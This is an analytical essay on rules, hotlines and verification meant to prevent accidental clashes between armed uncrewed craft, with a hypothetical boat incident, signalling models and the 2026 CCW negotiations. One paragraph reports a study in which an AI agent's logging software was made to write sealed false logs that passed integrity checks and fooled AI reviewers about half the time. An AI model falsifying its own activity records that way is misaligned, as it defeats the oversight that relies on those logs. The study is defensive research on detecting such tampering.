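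War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart's summary, lists the gaps in these rules. The memorandum and the Code both define warships in a way that appears to exclude uncrewed ones. The memorandum tells commanders not to shine lasers at people, but it doesn't cover interference with a drone's camera or control link. It also assumes that ships can communicate on the usual radio frequencies, which uncrewed craft may not be equipped to use. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* adds that some rules require precautions that an uncrewed boat cannot take, such as keeping a constant lookout.

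In December 2016 a Chinese naval crew picked up an American underwater drone near the Philippines while its mother ship was close by, and China returned it five days later. In March 2023 Russian fighters over the Black Sea dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone and flew in front of it, until one struck it and it crashed. Shugart says the Russian pilots' actions would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. But he doubts that a better rule would have saved it, because the pilots were interfering on purpose.

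Shugart suggests that the United States start with a declaration, together with allies such as Japan and Australia, that it will apply the existing rules to its own uncrewed craft. It would then negotiate small amendments with China and finally a fuller agreement. The main measures are:

| Measure | What it would do | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extend sea and air rules to uncrewed craft | Make it a violation to harass a drone | A rival may harass it anyway |
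| Standard signals and radio frequencies | Let a captain hail a boat or its operator | A boat can send false signals |
| No blinding of sensors or jamming of control links | Leave fewer craft lost or acting alone | Jamming is a basic defence |
| Areas where uncrewed craft must be unarmed | Remove the risk of a mistaken shot there | Some weapons are easy to hide |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft | Make a stray drone less frightening | Outsiders cannot easily check |
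| Notice that a craft is out of control | Separate a runaway from an attack | The owner has to admit a failure |

The unarmed areas are a milder version of an idea from Horowitz and Scharre, who suggested keeping autonomous systems out of some places. They recognized that the most dangerous places are disputed waters, where staying away might look like giving up a claim. Shugart therefore expects the two sides to agree in advance on types of area rather than a permanent map, and either side could announce a particular area when tension rose.

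States would give up little by accepting the nuclear rule now, since Horowitz and Scharre knew of no state in 2021 that had deployed an uncrewed submarine or aircraft with nuclear weapons. Russia has since tested a nuclear-armed underwater drone, the Poseidon, and would not be bound by a deal between the United States and China. One expert told Shugart that the rule might conflict with the Pentagon's policy of not discussing whether particular ships or aircraft carry nuclear weapons.

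Shugart advises states to make rules about things others can observe, such as a craft's position, speed, lights and broadcasts. He considers it impractical to check whether a craft is under remote control or when its software would use force. This is a problem for the signal suggested above, because a captain most needs to know when the boat will fire. The captain would have to rely on the owner's word until the boat had behaved as promised in many encounters.

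Either side could suspend the measures, except the nuclear rule, at any time. A state that announced a suspension would at least give the other side a warning, which it would not get if the state simply broke the rules.

Shugart and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, tested the options in a tabletop exercise set around 2030, in which an American carrier group supported the Philippines against China and both sides had large numbers of uncrewed craft. According to Breaking Defense, the experts concluded that the United States should follow such rules even if China refused to follow them or cheated. The United States would probably program its craft that way in any case, and care by even one side reduces the number of accidents.

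The exercise also suggested that the rules may do little in a full-blown crisis. Both sides might then choose to confront each other with machines because losing one provokes less retaliation than losing a crew, as in Lin-Greenberg's wargames. A rule that gave a drone the same protection as a crewed ship could make its loss more serious, and so remove a relatively safe way for states to show resolve. States would do better to prohibit dangerous behaviour around drones without promising to treat the loss of a drone like the loss of a crew.

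Researchers have done little work on these measures. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a CNAS workshop on them, where one participant guessed that the group had spent more hours on the subject that day than anyone had before.

### An uncrewed boat opens fire

Suppose Westland keeps twelve armed, uncrewed boats around a reef that Eastland also claims. Their software may fire only at a vessel that has fired first. At dusk, an Eastland patrol vessel with thirty sailors aboard launches a flare to light up the water. One boat's software mistakes the flare for gunfire, and the boat fires its machine gun for three seconds, killing two sailors.

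Suppose first that the two states have no common rules. The patrol vessel's crew notice the boat's fire first. Within ten seconds their captain fires back, then radios headquarters that Westland has attacked. Two minutes after the first shot, the boat's report reaches its operator on shore. The report shows a flash from the patrol vessel, followed by the boat's own fire, so the operator tells the Westland fleet that Eastland fired first.

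At six minutes, Eastland's regional commander orders helicopters to destroy all twelve boats before another one fires. Westland's commander sees them coming and, believing that Eastland started the fight, orders a frigate to defend the boats. At twenty minutes, the frigate shoots down a helicopter with four people aboard. Neither commander has a number to call on the other side. An ambassador reaches the other side's foreign ministry after ninety minutes, by which time the governments have publicly accused each other of aggression.

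Now suppose they have agreed on rules. The boats broadcast that they are armed and will return fire. Foreign vessels keep a kilometre away and announce flares by radio. Both navies have duty officers who can call each other without permission from their capitals, and an owner must report an unplanned shot within five minutes. The patrol vessel would probably announce its flare, and the operator would hold the boats' fire.

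But suppose the patrol vessel's radio operator forgets. The boat fires, two sailors die and their captain fires back, too quickly for any message to prevent it. The next decisions take minutes, so a message can still affect them. At two minutes, Westland's operator orders all the boats to stop firing. Eleven confirm, but the one that fired does not. At four minutes, Westland's duty officer calls Eastland's to report this and to say that the frigate will stay where it is and that Eastland may destroy the silent boat. Eastland's commander can see on radar whether the frigate moves. At six minutes, the commander sends one helicopter to collect the wounded and another to sink the silent boat, with orders to leave the other boats alone unless they fire.

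The duty officer should not call the shot a malfunction, because nobody knows that yet. What Westland can truthfully say changes as it learns more:

| Time after the shot | What Westland can truthfully say | What it does not yet know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 minutes | "Our boat fired. Its operator did not order this. We have told it to stop, and it has not confirmed." | Why it fired, and whether anyone else sent it an order |
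| 20 minutes | "Nobody in the fleet's chain of command ordered the shot." | Whether a hacker interfered |
| 2 hours | "The government did not order it, and we are bringing the other boats home." | Whether the software has a general fault |
| Several days | "The software mistook your flare for gunfire. Here is the recording." | Whether it would make other mistakes |

An early message can be accurate only if it claims little. Westland would damage its credibility if it blamed a hacker after ten minutes and found a software error the next day. Eastland must still decide how far to believe a careful message, but the commander can act on part of it without trusting Westland, by watching the frigate.

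Four minutes is an ambitious time limit for sending such a message. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a teleprinter hotline between their leaders in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when some messages had taken hours to arrive. On 8 June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, which they said they had mistaken for an Egyptian ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying towards the area only to investigate. This is the kind of message that prevents a misreading, but it went out about three hours after the attack began. To send one within four minutes, a navy would have to write most of it beforehand and let a fairly junior officer send it.

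### Unanswered calls and false signals

Eastland's duty officer might not answer the call. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach Chinese officials. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Shugart suggests in a CNAS report that China regards military contacts as a reward for good behaviour, while the United States thinks they matter most when relations are at their worst.

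A state can partly avoid this problem by sending messages that need no answer. Westland could announce on an open radio channel that its boat is out of control. The patrol vessel's captain would hear this even if nobody in Eastland's capital answered the telephone. But a public announcement is more embarrassing than a private call, so governments would be slower to approve it.

A harder objection is that safety rules protect the side that behaves provocatively. Chinese officials have long complained that American ships and aircraft come too close to China's coast, and rules that make these patrols safer also make them easier to continue. War on the Rocks suggests that China makes encounters seem risky to discourage them. If so, it would lose a useful tool by agreeing to behave predictably. The American and Soviet navies were in more similar positions in 1972, since each regularly shadowed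 the other and both had ships at risk. A rule for uncrewed craft would be fairer to China if it also limited how close armed ones could come to a coast, but the United States would probably resist that.

Rules may limit the damage even when a state wants a confrontation. India and China had agreements that restricted weapons along their disputed border. When their troops fought there in June 2020, at least 24 soldiers died, but the troops used fists and clubs instead of guns. Software could follow a similar rule against firing in a disputed area, though it would lack a less lethal way to fight.

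Predictable machines are also easier to exploit. If a boat always turns away from an approaching ship, a rival can drive it out of the area by steering at it. Shugart warns that an adversary may provoke uncrewed craft to learn about their programming from how they react. A navy could limit this by using separate settings for peace and war, but the peacetime rules would then be a poor guide to the craft's behavior once fighting looks likely.

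Enemies can also imitate signals. Ships broadcast their identity and position over a system called AIS, which does not verify what they report. In June 2021, AIS tracks showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while both were in port in Odesa. A forged announcement that a boat was out of control could make a real attack look like an accident. Codes that only the owner can generate would prevent third parties from forging these announcements, but would not stop the owner from lying.

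The best protection against such a lie is to penalize it. Under the imagined rules, Eastland may sink any boat that Westland declares out of control. Westland loses little if the declaration is true, because it cannot use the boat anyway, but if it is lying, it loses the boat it was trying to attack with, provided that Eastland can hit the boat in time.

### What the United States and China have agreed

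China and the United States have working channels for crewed ships and aircraft. Under a 1998 agreement, their navies hold regular talks on safety at sea. China cancelled the talks in 2022 over an American politician's visit to Taiwan and resumed them in 2024. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers met from 18 to 20 November 2026 and reviewed how both sides had followed the 2014 rules that year. These talks are the closest equivalent to the yearly American-Soviet meetings and the obvious place to discuss uncrewed craft, but neither side appears to have announced that it will extend the rules to cover them.

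The United States and China have made more visible progress on AI in general. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, nevertheless say the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

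Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification, and judges them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. It is also unclear what will count as an AI incident. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed the channel to a Chinese vice premier as a way to report incidents that affect national security. These could include an uncrewed boat opening fire, but a message sent through civilian ministries would probably reach the other navy too late.

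The military memorandum would therefore matter more for such an incident. A joint working group discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). In mid-November, Церковный's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements within the American administration were slowing the talks. The two militaries do not appear to have signed the memorandum by early December.

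Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, and Bessent then described an understanding on military AI in a television interview. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it. The first is that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Taken literally, the first would rule out most autonomous weapons, including the Phalanx gun in its automatic mode. The second would allow nearly all of them, because a person would still launch the operation. It would not apply to a single uncrewed boat that fires for three seconds, because that is not a major military operation.

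## Whether a disclosure can be believed

A state that attacked on purpose has a good reason to call the attack a malfunction. In the imagined incident at the reef, Eastland's commander could check part of Westland's message by watching a frigate on radar. Most messages about autonomous weapons are harder to check, so the recipient has to consider how often a lying state would send the same message.

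### Cheap talk, costly signals and evidence

Political scientists call a statement cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by making it and the recipient cannot check it. "Nobody ordered this" is cheap talk if it comes without evidence and the sender would suffer nothing for lying. A statement is more convincing if the recipient can check it, for example against its own radar, or if making it requires a sacrifice that a liar would be unwilling to make.

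To make a disclosure believable, a state must back it with an action that would hurt a liar more than an honest state. Suppose Westland withdraws its other boats after the shooting. It misses some patrols if the shooting was an accident, but gives up the boats it meant to attack with if the shooting was the start of an attack. The withdrawal is therefore better evidence of an accident than an apology would be.

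Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes between sinking costs, which a state pays at once, and tying its hands, which means arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds instalment costs and reducible costs. A state could use any of them to reassure a neighbour about its autonomous weapons:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
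| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | It fits every armed boat with an expensive backup link for recalling it |
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its word | It publicly promises no autonomous attacks within 10 km of the border |
| Instalment | Regularly from now on, whatever it does | It commits itself to paying for foreign observers every year |
| Reducible | At once, but it recovers some of the money if it keeps its word | It deposits compensation money with a neutral body for ten years |

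In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost could make a signal more credible when they were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low. A modest deposit might therefore reassure a neighbouring state, although people in an experiment have far less at stake than a government whose soldiers have died.

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) uses a model of crisis bargaining to show that statements can change what adversaries believe about each other's intentions even when lying carries no direct penalty. A state that sounds hostile may drive its rival to arm, find allies or strike first, so it has a reason not to sound hostile unless it means it. This makes threats more credible but does little for excuses, because a false report of a malfunction encourages the rival to relax, which is what an attacker wants.

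### How far a message should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows how far new evidence should change a belief by comparing how often that evidence would appear under each explanation. In a hypothetical set of 200 attacks by a rival's machines, the rival's government ordered 100 and malfunctions caused the other 100. The rival sends a "loss of control" message after 90 of the malfunctions and 30 of the ordered attacks. The victim knows these rates but cannot tell which attacks were ordered.

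The victim receives 120 messages, 30 of which follow ordered attacks. A message should therefore lower its belief in an order from 50 to 25 per cent:

P(order | message) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25

The victim hears nothing after the other 80 attacks. The rival ordered 70 of those, so silence should raise the victim's belief that the rival ordered the attack to about 88 per cent. Silence becomes a reason for alarm only once the states have a channel for such messages.

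| What the rival can send | Belief in an order after the message | Belief in an order after silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A message that follows 30% of ordered attacks | 25% | 88% |
| A message that follows 90% of ordered attacks | 50% | 50% |
| A message with a record that only 5% of attackers could fake | 5% | 90% |

A message claiming a malfunction is useless if attackers send it as readily as innocent states do. A record that is hard to fake is very useful, but only if honest states can nearly always produce it. The last row assumes that honest states produce one after 90 per cent of malfunctions.

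The effect also depends on what the victim believed beforehand, and evidence matters most between states that already expect the worst of each other. Suppose relations are so bad that the victim starts out 80 per cent sure of an order, which is odds of 4 to 1. The plain message is three times as likely after a malfunction as after an order, so it changes the odds to 4 to 3 and leaves the victim 57 per cent sure of an order. The record is 18 times as likely after a malfunction, so it would leave the victim only 18 per cent sure.

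An innocent state may stay silent because its operator hasn't noticed the shot, an enemy has jammed the link, or a duty officer is waiting for permission to call. The victim would find silence less alarming if it knew the line had failed. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow have sent test messages every hour for this reason. Navies could do the same on a channel for autonomous weapons, so that a victim waiting for an explanation would already know if the line was down.

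### When to retaliate

The victim must also weigh two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability it assigns to the rival having ordered the attack, L1 the loss from answering an accident with force, and L2 the loss from ignoring a real attack. Retaliation has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L1, and holding back has an expected loss of p × L2. Retaliation is therefore better if p exceeds L1/(L1 + L2). If L1 is 2 and L2 is 3, the threshold is 40 per cent.

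A victim with that threshold and no channel would retaliate after all 200 attacks, because its belief would stay at 50 per cent. The messages change the outcome as follows:

| | Malfunctions it answers with force | Ordered attacks it ignores | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No channel | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Message after 30% of ordered attacks | 10 | 30 | 110 |
| Message after 90% of ordered attacks | 100 | 0 | 200 |
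| Message with a record that 5% could fake | 10 | 5 | 35 |

The channel does less to keep the peace if the victim is cautious. If L1 is 3 and L2 is 2, the threshold is 60 per cent, and without a channel the victim would never retaliate. With the plain message, it would retaliate whenever it heard nothing, so the channel would cause ten mistaken retaliations after malfunctions. The victim's total loss would still fall from 200 to 90, because it would also retaliate against most of the real attacks.

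Real governments cannot reliably estimate these losses, and can often wait. Waiting is sensible if better evidence is coming and the rival can do little more harm in the meantime, but dangerous if the rival may be about to launch several hundred more drones.

### Attackers who use the channel

The rate of 30 per cent is unlikely to last, because an attacker who knows that a message will prevent retaliation has a strong reason to send one. If attackers sent it after 60 per cent of ordered attacks, a victim who received it would put the probability that the attack was ordered at 40 per cent, the threshold for retaliation. Above that rate, the message would no longer prevent retaliation, even when an honest state sent it. Lying therefore has to carry a penalty, as it does under the imagined rule that lets Eastland sink any boat Westland declares out of control.

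The channel also lets some attackers escape punishment. The victim with the 40 per cent threshold retaliated after every attack when there was no channel, but with the plain message it lets 30 of the 100 attackers go. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, find a similar problem in a model inspired by cyberwarfare, in which a defender sees an unreliable signal of whether an attack occurred and who was responsible. Fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence in their model, but some other improvements in information weaken it. For example, a defender who could obtain near certainty may stop retaliating on weaker evidence, which attackers can exploit. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* makes the same point, that adversaries are more aggressive when they expect the victim to be too unsure to respond.

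Baliga and colleagues find that a defender does better if it can commit in advance to a retaliation policy, which may mean responding less forcefully when the evidence is very ambiguous. A state could announce that it will answer an unexplained drone attack by destroying only the drones involved. An attacker would then know that a false message could not save its drones, and an innocent state would not have to fear that sending its message late would lead to war.

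Their model also allows for several possible attackers, which matters if someone has hacked the weapon. In 1998 the Pentagon at first blamed Iraq for intrusions into its computers, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the intrusions seemed to come from. The culprits were three teenagers in California and Israel. Engineers in Iran made the opposite mistake, blaming faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage for more than a year while the Stuxnet worm was wrecking their centrifuges. In both cases the victims had plenty of time to examine the computers involved. A victim with only the wreckage of a foreign drone would find it even harder to tell whether the weapon had been hacked or was faulty.

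### Openness that reassures and exposes

A state could make its statements more believable by letting its rival see more, but the rival might use what it saw against it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state may arm in secret and another monitors it. The monitor must see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it would rather attack, or build weapons to exploit what it has learned, than keep the agreement. No agreement is possible if reassuring the monitor takes more openness than the other state can safely allow.

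Leaving out a discount for later payoffs, the arming state resists the temptation to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the monitor can offer for complying, G is what the state gains by succeeding, and k is what it loses by trying. If S is 3, G is 10 and k is 0.5, the monitor must detect 38 per cent of unfinished attempts when λ is 0.2, but 56 per cent when λ is 0.25. Secretly building a missile takes years, but an army could add an autonomous mode to its drones overnight, so the monitor would need to see a great deal to catch the change in time.

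Iraq shows what can happen when no level of openness satisfies both sides. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. According to Coe and Vaynman, it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would exploit them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American analysts had little direct evidence that the programmes continued, but they put this down to Iraq's skill at hiding them. The United States invaded in 2003. Withholding information is weak evidence of guilt when an innocent state would also have a strong reason to do it, and a state that overlooks this reason will be far too confident that the other is guilty.

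The problem is milder when outsiders can see enough for themselves. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied 24 military technologies and found almost no agreements on those that look like their civilian versions and have many uses throughout the armed forces and the economy. They place drones in this "dead zone" and expect AI to join them. Like Shugart, they would regulate behaviour instead, although they accept that other states could then respond to a violation only after it had caused harm.

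Independent checks are rare. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) analysed 128 arms control treaties and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

### Inspecting hardware and software

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) apply Coe and Vaynman's trade-off to weapons with AI. Inspecting a drone's software may reveal its weaknesses, and the owner can change the software once the inspectors have left.

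Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast verifying AI systems with verifying the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. A neutron count is a physical measurement that experts from both sides can agree on, and it reveals little else about the missile. No comparable measurement exists for an AI system. Researchers can partly work out what happens inside a neural network, but not well enough to convince every expert that it will never choose a target.

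Lamberth and Scharre suggest several ways round the problem. Software might one day let inspectors confirm how a program behaves without seeing its code. Devices on each weapon could alert inspectors to any change. Engineers could build the permitted program into read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite by radio. But someone could still swap the chip, and an army would be reluctant to go to war with drones it could not update to recognise new camouflage.

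Special chips could also help verify a disclosure. In a proposed technology called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a small security processor beside an AI chip produces statements about the chip's behaviour that others can check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes certificates, signed by the chip, that confirm which model produced a result from which inputs. Such a certificate might show that a drone was running the licensed version of its software when it fired.

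A rival would still have to trust the chip. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and expect similar fears about security processors. They suggest that rivals design the processor together, or that each side makes one and the device locks if the two processors disagree. Inspectors would also take random samples from the factory. If 1,000 devices were compromised, testing one in every 1,000 devices produced would give inspectors a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

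This plan suits data centres better than drones. Aarne and Petrie propose it for the most powerful AI chips, which a small attack drone doesn't need. A device that locks when two processors produce different results is also unattractive in a weapon that has to work after a rough landing. An army keeps its drones for years, which gives it plenty of time to tamper with them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that making chips tamper-proof still faces major technical challenges.

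People may be a better source of information than chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends protecting whistleblowers and letting inspectors interview staff, partly because people can answer broader questions than a technical test can. Dozens of technicians would probably know if a battalion had installed an unlicensed version of its software, but few would dare tell a foreign inspector, especially in a dictatorship.

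### Proving who gave the order

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, thought it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option. They proposed checking after a disputed attack whether a person had ordered it. Their scheme was for a treaty that bans most autonomous weapons and requires a human to choose each target. It works like this:

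1. When an operator orders a shot, the console saves what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands, the command, and codes that identify the operator and the commander. The state keeps this record.
2. A device attached to the console computes a hash of the record and stores it with the time. A hash is a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes even one bit of the record. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design is public.
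3. The console sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors regularly collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about tactics.
5. If another state disputes an attack, the owner produces the record. Inspectors check that it matches the hash and that the command came before the shot.

A command recorded by a console's glass box would be good evidence that a human ordered an attack. After a malfunction, however, the state that owns the weapon has to prove that nobody ordered it. A missing command is much weaker evidence, because an officer might have used a console without a glass box. An autonomous weapon also receives no separate command for each shot. A state could instead seal its orders for the whole mission before launch. If a drone then attacked something outside the area in those orders, the sealed copy would support the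 claim of a malfunction, unless an officer had sealed harmless orders and loaded different ones.

A hash also cannot show that a record was true when it was written. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with the software that runs AI agents and logs what they do. The researchers made one such program write and seal false logs in 28 runs, and the seal passed its check every time. In another set of logs, the best AI reader noticed only about half of the careful alterations. Comparing the program's log with a second log kept outside the program worked much better. In one test, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

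For weapons, the second log could come from a glass box that inspectors control, or from the victim's own radar and radio receivers. The radar would show when and where the boat turned, and a forged record would have to match. But Dai and colleagues controlled the computer that kept their second log, whereas a glass box would spend months in the hands of the army being monitored. Probably more than 5 per cent of attackers could fake such a record. An attack drone may also destroy its own box when it explodes.

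Even a perfect record would arrive too late for the first decision. In the incident at the reef, Westland needed several days to produce its recording, and Eastland's commander had six minutes. The record would still help if governments knew it was coming, because a leader who falsely reported a malfunction would risk exposure within a week. If that risk led leaders to send false reports in 10 per cent of ordered attacks instead of 30 per cent, the first message alone would be enough for Eastland to lower its estimate of the chance of an ordered attack to 10 per cent.

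### Restraint that does not depend on promises

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two weaknesses in promises that also apply to promises about autonomous weapons. A state may gain little by breaking a promise today but a great deal once it has enough drones to destroy a neighbour's air force on the ground. Even if its current leaders are sincere, their successors may want something else. A rival also cannot count on voters to enforce the promise, since they may not punish a leader for deceiving an enemy.

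Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", measures that would make it very hard for a state to do what it has promised not to do. For example, an army could store its drones' warheads 200 kilometres from the drones. A neighbouring state would not need to trust the software or the government, because satellite images would probably show the lorries bringing the warheads forward. The army would need time to fetch the warheads if it were attacked, so it might accept this arrangement only for weapons it did not need at short notice.

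A disclosure does not have to convince a rival fully. Patell and Guest argue that restraint is easier to demonstrate when the rival is unsure of a state's capabilities and intentions, because a modest increase in the rival's confidence may be enough to prevent an attack. Similarly, a victim that starts at 50 per cent only has to end up below the retaliation threshold of 40 per cent.

### What a published licence adds

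A licence shows what an authority approved, not what software the army installed. A neighbouring state that cannot check the software therefore cannot rely on the licence as proof that a drone will not attack lorries or that it will stop after forty minutes.

Like declared peacetime limits, a disclosure gives the neighbour a standard to compare the drone's behaviour with. The authority could also publish a hash of the approved software, which would reveal nothing about how the software works. A neighbour that recovered a crashed drone could compute the hash of the program on board and compare the two. This would work only if the drone's memory was still readable, and other governments might suspect the neighbour of lying about what it had found.

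A licence that works also makes malfunctions rarer, and so harder to believe in. Suppose that over ten years a rival orders four attacks and its unlicensed weapons malfunction four times. If licensing prevents three of the malfunctions, four of the remaining five attacks are deliberate, and the victim should start out 80 per cent sure of an order. As calculated earlier, the plain message lowers that only to 57 per cent. A victim with a 40 per cent threshold would retaliate even when the message was true. The expected number of mistaken retaliations in ten years is then:

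| | No message | Plain message | Message with a record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlicensed weapons, four malfunctions | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Licensed weapons, one malfunction | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Each control helps on its own, but adding a licence to a plain message raises the number of mistaken retaliations from 0.4 to 1. The victim still does better overall with the licence, because it no longer ignores attackers who lie. But the two controls work well together to prevent accidental wars only if the owner can support its message with evidence.

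The owner can also make its explanations more believable by reporting malfunctions that hurt nobody. A neighbour that has received twelve reports in a year of drones straying or locking on to the wrong object has more reason to believe that a later death was also caused by a malfunction. Such reports are fairly credible because they embarrass the owner without excusing any harm. A licensing authority that already collects them could pass a summary to the neighbour.

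### True disclosures that alarm

Honest information can also make a crisis worse. Lamberth and Scharre warn that a device that reports every software change might send an alert on the eve of a conflict when an army has only made a permitted improvement. Other states could take the alert as a sign of cheating. Armies are especially likely to update their software when they expect a war, so the alerts would tend to come when a misreading is most dangerous.

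A true disclosure can also reveal a weakness that a rival can exploit. If Westland explains that its boat mistook a flare for gunfire, Eastland learns how to make the other boats open fire. Westland would be wise to repair those boats before explaining, but Eastland may take the delay as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman add that voluntary reports can lead to conclusions the sender did not intend. If a state declares peacetime limits for nine of its ten drone battalions, its neighbours will wonder why it left out the tenth.

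Even a costly signal can backfire. *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, cautions that signals can confuse some audiences and recommends that governments practise them in exercises with rivals as well as allies. For example, Westland withdraws its boats to reassure Eastland, but an officer in Eastland might think that Westland is clearing the area before a missile strike.

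States could reduce the alarm by agreeing beforehand on what is routine. If an army normally updates its drones on the first Monday of each month, an alert on that day should worry nobody, while one on a Thursday night during a crisis would call for an explanation. An army planning a surprise attack could still avoid suspicion by waiting for the first Monday.

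## What states have agreed to and what they have refused

States would have to agree in advance on nearly every measure described so far, including on what counts as a routine update. In 2026 they reached two agreements on autonomous weapons under the CCW. Neither requires a state to license a weapon or to tell another state anything about it.

### The consensus text of September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts met formally for 30 days over three years to write elements of an "instrument", a word that could mean a treaty or a non-binding document. It finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026, though its report is dated 4 September. The elements are not binding, and the Group only recommended that the Review Conference endorse them.

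The following week, delegates from 26 states discussed the result in the conference's preparatory committee. The table compares the Group's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS rolling text, with the report as delegates described it in the United Nations transcript. The table omits the definition in paragraph 25 because it only determines which weapons the rest of the text covers.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 | Licence or duty to inform? |
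| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibitions | No use of weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as it requires | Keeps prohibitions, but not the one on effects | No. Each state judges its own weapons |
| Making, keeping and transferring | Limits on weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Nothing | No |
| Human control | Judgement and control suited to the context, with limits on each mission | Control and human judgement, direct or indirect, with some basic measures | No. The user sets any limits |
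| Legal review | Before use and after significant changes, with voluntary exchange of practices | A review, but no repeat after changes | No. The state reviews itself |
| Testing and bias | Realistic tests and steps against bias | Steps against bias, and a requirement that people can understand the weapon's effects | No. There is no pass mark |
| Accountability | People stay responsible, and states investigate incidents internally | People stay responsible | No. Other states need not hear of an incident |

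The December draft came closest to a licence in its measures for human control. It asked states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, the same four things as the imagined licence for the drone that hunts self-propelled guns. But the state using the drone would set these limits itself and could loosen them at any time. No authority could refuse permission at the start or withdraw it after six wrong attacks.

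The draft had one sentence on information exchange. It encouraged "the voluntary exchange of relevant practices" in legal reviews, as far as national security and commercial secrecy allowed. A state could follow this advice by explaining which questions its lawyers ask, but the sentence would not have required it to share anything. The delegates' accounts do not show whether the sentence was still in the text after the last week of negotiations.

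The draft also required states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that might violate humanitarian law. If Westland's boat killed two sailors at the reef, the report would go to Westland's own officials, not to Eastland. Some governments may have objected even to this. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the Chair reduced one paragraph on accountability, probably this one, to its essence so that it would not interfere in internal matters.

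Human Rights Watch reports that the Group also narrowed the text's scope from international law in general to humanitarian law. Any later version with that scope would offer little guidance on how an armed boat should behave near a foreign patrol in peacetime, when misreading is often most dangerous.

### What the Group cut, and who wanted it cut

On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the Chair circulated a revised draft that no longer contained the retention clause. It still contained safeguards on reliability, which Armenia's delegate welcomed that day. The references to reliability, predictability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations no longer appeared in the report the Group adopted.

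Brazil's delegate complained that the words "reliability", "predictability" and "traceability" had been in every earlier version, but the December draft did not use them. Ireland traced them to the Chair's version of 5 June, so they may have been added fairly recently, or dropped and later restored.

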